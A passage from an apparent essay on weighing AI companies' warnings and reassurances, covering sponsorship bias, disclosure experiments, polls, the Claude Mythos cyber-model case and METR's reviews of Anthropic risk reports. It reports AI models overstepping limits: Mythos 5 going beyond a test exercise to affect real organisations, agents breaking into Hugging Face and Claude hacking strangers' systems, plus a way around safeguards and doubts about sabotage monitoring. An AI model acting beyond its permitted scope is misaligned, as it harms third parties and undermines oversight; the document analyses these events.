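The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first row, low for the second and very low for the third. The sponsored studies looked no worse by the usual technical standards, and were better at keeping participants and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. A company can get a favourable result from a well-run trial by choosing a weak competitor to test against, or too low a dose of a good one. It may also sponsor trials mainly of drugs that already look promising, in which case part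 of the difference isn't bias.

A newer study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found a similar pattern. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and in 80% of those with both industry and other funding.

The ratio of 1.27 can help to estimate a likelihood ratio, though it isn't one itself. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and independent studies are favourable for 90% of the drugs that work and 30% of those that don't, which is 60% overall. A favourable independent study then has a likelihood ratio of 3. Sponsored studies would be favourable 1.27 times as often, or about 76% of the time, perhaps for 95% of the drugs that work and 57% of those that don't. Their likelihood ratio would be 1.67. So sponsorship makes a favourable study weaker evidence, but it lowers the likelihood ratio much less than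 the profit motive did in the executive's case, where the ratio fell from 4.5 to 1.125.

That comparison probably understates how much a speaker's interest can affect an AI warning. Drug trials follow written plans, count measurable outcomes and often have to satisfy a regulator. Interest can have a larger effect on studies that depend more on judgement, such as those of whether a drug is worth its price, which require assumptions about future costs and how long the benefit lasts. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?*, a review of such studies for cholesterol-lowering drugs, found that every study with drug-company sponsorship reached a favourable conclusion about the sponsor's drug. If a sponsored study would come out favourable whatever the truth is, its result has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the reader's belief. An estimate of the chance of extinction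 depends on judgement even more than these studies do.

Drug companies want people to believe that their products work and are safe, and none of these medical studies describes a company exaggerating the dangers of its own drug. The findings therefore apply most directly to AI companies' claims that their models are capable and their safeguards adequate. They apply to warnings only if alarm helps to sell AI, which is disputed.

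### When disclosing a conflict makes advice worse

Many professions deal with conflicts of interest by requiring people to disclose them. The largest conflicts in AI need no disclosure, because everyone knows that Anthropic sells AI. But *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that listeners who know about a conflict generally don't discount the advice enough, and that disclosure can make the advice itself worse.

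Daylian Cain describes the experiment in detail in his dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. The 147 participants were students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some, the estimators, guessed the value of six jars of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw the jars for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The others, the advisers, examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. Some advisers earned more if the estimator guessed accurately, and the rest earned more if the estimator guessed high. The jars contained $18.16 on average.

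| What advisers earned more for | Did estimators know? | Average advice | Advice minus the adviser's own private estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | Yes | $16.48 | Less than $1 either way |
| A high guess | No | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| A high guess | Yes | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. The researchers suggest that advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice may exaggerate further to make up for it, and may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. On the listeners' side, Cain points to experiments on anchoring, the tendency of a number people have just heard to influence their own estimates. In one of these, he and Don Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after suggesting a figure 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the figure came from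 someone trying to push their answer up or down. The figures still influenced their answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

A percentage such as Hubinger's could work the same way. Someone who hears "more than 10%" and suspects it is too high may settle on 5%, with no better reason for 5% than for 0.1%.

Disclosure sometimes reduces bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review experiments in which it did, because advisers could acquire a bad reputation or listeners could punish them. But they object that lies were unrealistically easy to detect in these experiments. Real advisers can usually say that they gave their honest opinion, and most of them are telling the truth, because their bias is unintentional. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a later experiment with coin jars by Deck and Tracy, found that compulsory disclosure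 can make the problem worse, but may be unnecessary where advisers have to compete for clients.

AI warnings resemble the coin experiment in some ways. An executive who expects half his audience to dismiss him as a salesman has a reason to exaggerate, and nobody can check later whether his estimate of the chance of extinction was honest. But the students heard from one adviser at a time, while the public hears from Amodei, Huang, LeCun and many others who contradict one another. An AI company can also be punished for some of its statements, such as those in Anthropic's prospectus, which described the danger more mildly than Amodei's essays did.

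The experiment involved students playing for a few dollars, so its exact figures shouldn't be applied to chief executives. But it does suggest that listeners can know a speaker has a stake and still not make the right allowance for it.

### What Americans believe and whom they trust

Several polls taken after the September 2026 warnings show how ordinary Americans judged them. Politico published one on 16 September. The London polling firm Public First (not the American campaign group Public First Action) questioned 2,064 adults online in the three days before publication, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. About half thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% thought such statements were marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk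 AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, calls the 26% who doubt the industry's sincerity a "loud minority". But a warning can be both sincere and useful for marketing, so that figure may understate how many people suspect a commercial motive.

In the same poll, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Among Harris voters, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters. The gap was slightly larger on pausing development, which 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters favoured.

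Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Only 3% trusted them a lot. Since 73% and 74% add up to 147%, at least 47% of Americans must have been both concerned about the danger and distrustful of AI company leaders, the best-known people warning about it.

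That combination makes sense, because those people may have formed their view of the danger from other sources, such as the news about the Hugging Face break-in. They may also think that the leaders are honest about the danger and still distrust them to handle it. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, which fits this reading. A Bentley University and Gallup survey published earlier in the year suggests that the distrust was not new. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that only 27% of Americans in that survey trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

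It is harder to say how far the warnings changed anyone's mind. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March, but the question didn't mention extinction. Support for a slowdown was broad by the autumn. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes an October poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast. Neither slowdown finding comes with an earlier result for the same question, so we can't tell how much of the support came from the September warnings.

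Poll respondents also lose nothing by exaggerating their fears. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some of those who said extinction was likely but didn't name AI may have felt that nothing they did would make a difference. But anyone who really thought extinction was likely would have an obvious reason to put it above taxes, so many of these respondents were probably expressing a general dislike of AI.

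## Checking a warning without relying on the speaker: the case of Claude Mythos

Even people who know that a speaker has a stake make poor allowance for it, so it is better to check the warning itself where possible. Few readers can test an AI model, but they can find out who has. They can work through a warning in this order:

1. Split it into claims about what AI can do now, what it will be able to do later, and what people should do about it.
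2. Ask what we would expect to see if each claim were false.
3. Find out who has tested the claims, who paid the testers, and what the testers could see.
4. Look up how the speaker's earlier predictions turned out.
5. Judge the remedy separately, because people can propose a bad remedy for a real danger.

Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of its Claude Mythos model is a good case for this kind of check. The warning was specific, the company had plenty to gain from it, and a government laboratory published its own tests about a week later.

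### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reported that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws that the software's developers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wrote that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws. It expected others to have the same ability before long, with possibly severe effects on economies, public safety and national security.

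Anthropic therefore did not release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted them to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

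The warning was also good for business because, unlike a warning about extinction, it gave customers a reason to buy the model. If attackers will soon have such a tool, a bank has a reason to buy it first and search its own software for flaws. Participants who used up their free credits would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) shows that Amazon's cloud service offered the model to approved customers that same day, as "a fundamentally new model class".

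Anthropic could also improve its standing with the government, less than two months after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The company said it was discussing the model's abilities with American officials, and that these abilities gave the United States another reason to keep a decisive lead in AI.

By delaying Mythos, Anthropic gave up what ordinary customers would have paid for its best model. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in October Amodei listed the delay among the company's commercially costly decisions. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive, but thinks that other considerations, some of them not obvious to the public, forced Anthropic to make several of them. For example, if Anthropic had lacked the computers to serve Mythos to everyone, the delay would have cost it less than it seemed.

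### What would count against each claim

The announcement contained at least five claims, and different evidence would count against each.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What we would expect if it were false |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos finds serious flaws that experts missed | Present ability | Maintainers reject its reports or find only trivial faults |
| It is much better at this than earlier models | Present ability | Earlier models do about as well in the same tests |
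| Others will soon have similar models | Future ability | Rivals still lag far behind a year later |
| Attackers with such models could do severe damage | Future harm | Damage hardly rises after attackers get them, even where defences are poor |
| Defenders should have the model first | Remedy | Partners repair few flaws before attackers catch up |

### What outsiders found

Anthropic described three examples in its announcement: a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, and a group of flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. It said the maintainers had fixed all of these flaws. All three projects publish their code, so programmers can look for the fixes without taking Anthropic's word for it.

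For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full description of the flaw. If anyone alters the description, the code no longer matches. Once Anthropic publishes the description, readers can use the hash to confirm that the company had already written it in April. They would still need an expert to tell them whether the flaw was serious.

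By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, or about 200 for each of the roughly 50 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). This count is weaker evidence than the public repairs because Anthropic reported it. Some partners also had an interest in the project's success. Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against attacks. But a software company gains little from admitting that its products contained hundreds of serious flaws.

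The best outside test came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with early access to the model. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that AISI's task was not to judge Anthropic's motives, and that it had been testing AI models' cyber skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a practice system to retrieve hidden data. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The other kind is a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with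 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, so three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But no earlier model had finished even once. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished 6 times out of 10 and also completed a second network that the first version had failed to complete. The newer version also outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

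Mythos could find serious flaws and was better than earlier models at long attacks. The comparison with "all but the most skilled humans" is less certain, because AISI compared Mythos with other models and only estimated how long a person would need.

### The best evidence that it was hype

Critics could cite the limits of AISI's tests as well as the case of GPT-2, which OpenAI had withheld in 2019 over fears that proved premature. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system. Tom Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, reasonably concluded that it was not yet clear whether Mythos posed a fundamental threat.

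The evidence for a sudden leap is also weaker in some tests than in others. AISI found "continued improvement" in the separate exercises, where Mythos was not far ahead of other recent models, and a larger advance only in the long attacks. In June METR (2026) ran the next version, Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement". That doesn't seem to fit Amazon's description of a fundamentally new class of model. But the tasks were not hard enough to show the limits of what Mythos 5 could do, and METR relied partly on information from Anthropic. An on-trend model can also be dangerous if capabilities are improving quickly.

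Security staff also had practical objections. *Mythos or mirage* (Jowers, 2026), an article on the website of Airbus's security consultancy, urged them to "look past the marketing" to the operational liabilities the model would bring. A tool that reports hundreds of flaws creates work for the people who must check and repair them. Jowers' employer sells security advice, so he had a stake in the subject too.

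The programmer Simon Willison was more favourable. Willison (2026) gave his opinion in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* on the day of the announcement, when he had little besides Anthropic's account to go on. A week later, Willison (2026) wrote that AISI's independent analysis backed up the company's claims. He also quoted Drew Breunig, who had noticed that AISI's results improved as it used more tokens. Breunig concluded that defenders would have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers spent on exploiting them, which would mean both that the danger is real and that Anthropic profits from it.

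### What happened as similar models spread

Anthropic was right that others would soon have similar abilities. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #181* that OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level on its own scale, but kept it on track for wide release. Epoch AI estimates that models anyone can download lag six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. If that estimate applies to Mythos Preview, such models reached roughly its April level in October or November.

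Anthropic soon sold a similar model itself. According to the website mythos.one, it released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the April announcement. Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Trusted partners can use Mythos 5 with some of these safeguards removed. By October, security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models.

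News reports often described Mythos as too powerful or dangerous for public release, but that version of the warning did not last long. Anthropic's statement was narrower. The company said in April that it would not release Mythos Preview generally, but hoped to release models of the same class once it had better safeguards. Those safeguards were the weak point, since the government cited a way around Fable 5's safeguards in the same month Fable 5 was released.

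The claim about severe damage is the hardest to test. The break-ins that caused the most alarm that summer came from tests of AI models, not from criminals using them. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said on 18 August that it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

AISI had a similar accident with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access for an exercise on a simulated network, without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's April warning was too narrow in this respect, because it was about people misusing such a model, and nobody had asked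 Mythos 5 to do this.

Nobody knows how much damage criminals would have done with unrestricted access to Mythos in April. An absence of serious attacks wouldn't by itself show that restricting access had prevented any. Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access in June, which offers a partial test. If access gave protection, the organisations that had it from April should have suffered fewer successful attacks by the summer than similar ones that joined later. The comparison would be rough, because Anthropic chose the most important organisations first, and attackers are also more interested in those.

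### How AI forecasts have turned out

Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so readers have to judge claims about future systems by trends and by how well the speaker has predicted progress before.

Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

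| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
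| AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher in December 2024) | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026 |

Some sceptics also made poor forecasts. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt predicted that AI would make this kind of progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives company leaders much lower marks. It had settled five well-known predictions by August and counted only one as correct, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses include Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five is a small sample, and the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which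 are probably bolder than most. The Ledger also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd treats it as a small error.

For comparison, the annual State of AI Report gives itself full marks for 33 of its 69 predictions since 2018, or 48%.

In a survey about AI progress in 2025, the median forecasts were close to the results on most tests but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, according to Epoch AI. Because forecasters underestimated progress in this field, the assumption that AI companies always exaggerate was a weak reason to discount Anthropic's April warning.

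Even a deliberately aggressive forecast was not far off. In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to about 75%, a pace at which a year's predicted progress takes 16 months. They were grading their own forecast, but Todd gives a similar range of 70% to 90%.

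Todd has an interest too, because he argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. Anyone who always expects fast progress will also look right during a period of very fast progress. Still, the record is a reason to take company leaders seriously when they say what AI will soon be able to do, while allowing for delay. Under Todd's rule, Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months for a swarm of agents that could take over the internet would become 6 to 36 months, or between March 2027 and September 2029.

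That record doesn't cover predictions about the harm AI will do. A company leader can be right about when AI will be able to write most software and wrong about whether it will kill anyone. And nobody could ever be shown to have predicted human extinction correctly.

### Was restricting access the right remedy?

The restriction could have been a mistake even if the danger was real. It could help only if defenders repaired flaws before attackers gained the ability to find them. If the partners could repair 100 flaws a day, for example, they would have needed 100 days to repair the 10,000 they had found by June, but Fable 5 was on sale after 63 days. The number of flaws repaired is therefore a better measure of success than the number found. In April, Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and on the repairs it could disclose.

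The restriction also let a private company decide whose software to protect first. Apple, Google and JPMorganChase already had some of the best security staff in the world. A hospital running old software had neither the model nor such staff, although it benefited if its suppliers fixed their products. Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem by suggesting that an independent body might eventually run such projects.

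AISI had no model to sell, and its advice cost much less to follow. It told organisations to install security updates regularly, control who can use their systems, configure them securely and keep proper logs. These measures are worth taking even if Anthropic exaggerated its warning.

The restriction was probably sensible. It did the public little harm, since most people could wait nine weeks for a better model, and it gave the makers of widely used software some time to repair it. The case for it would have been much weaker if Anthropic had asked for a permanent restriction, or for a law preventing competitors from releasing similar models.

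### Checking a reassurance

A company's claim that its models are safe needs the same kind of check. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, concluding that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. If this were false, we might expect Anthropic's monitoring to catch models attempting sabotage, but only if the monitoring was good.

METR reviewed this claim in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They also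 thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version.

If Anthropic's methods would have produced much the same report had the risk been higher, the report should hardly change a reader's estimate of the risk. METR's own judgement is better evidence, but the reassurance will not last, because it depends on the models' limited abilities, which are improving quickly.

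METR had reached a similar verdict in May on a different part of an earlier risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, and had cited a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

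A third review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed on 5 November. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic had to withdraw another reassurance. The campaigner Nathan Calvin complained that, after Claude hacked strangers' systems, the company wrote to Congress blaming a "misconfiguration" and denying that the incidents were evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic later walked back the letter and that Amodei agreed the company could have handled it better. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that explanation, so Congress was right to want a second opinion.

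### How independent the evaluators are

A second opinion is only useful if the evaluator is free to disagree. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. He also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He writes that an accountant with ties that close to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

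METR's conduct is mixed evidence of its independence. It has published harsh criticism of Anthropic's evidence, which an evaluator beholden to Anthropic would be unlikely to do. But in all three reviews it also agreed that the risk was low. An honest evaluator would agree if that were true, but so would a friendly one that criticized the evidence only to look strict. A review that rejected Anthropic's conclusion, and that Anthropic allowed to be published, would be much stronger evidence of independence.

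Money is less of a problem than access. METR has said it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free use of their models. British taxpayers pay for AISI. But both depend on companies to let them test models before release, and a company that dislikes the results can be less helpful next time. The British government, which runs AISI, also has wider interests, since it agreed with Anthropic in 2025 to explore using Claude in public services.

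Anthropic has given METR more access since September. For the October review, METR's staff had read only the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff now had nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team. They also had company computers and office space, and Anthropic had given up its veto over their risk analysis.

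The public did not get more evidence when METR got more access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), written with the new access, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, especially for a company worried about a race, but a company with something to hide would say the same. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing, so readers at least know that the evidence exists.

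Readers of that assessment now rely on METR's word, rather than Anthropic's, that the risk is low. METR's word would be easier to trust if a second evaluator, with the same access but different funders and no friends at the company, also reviewed the evidence. The two might still disagree, because METR writes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers are uncertain about it too.
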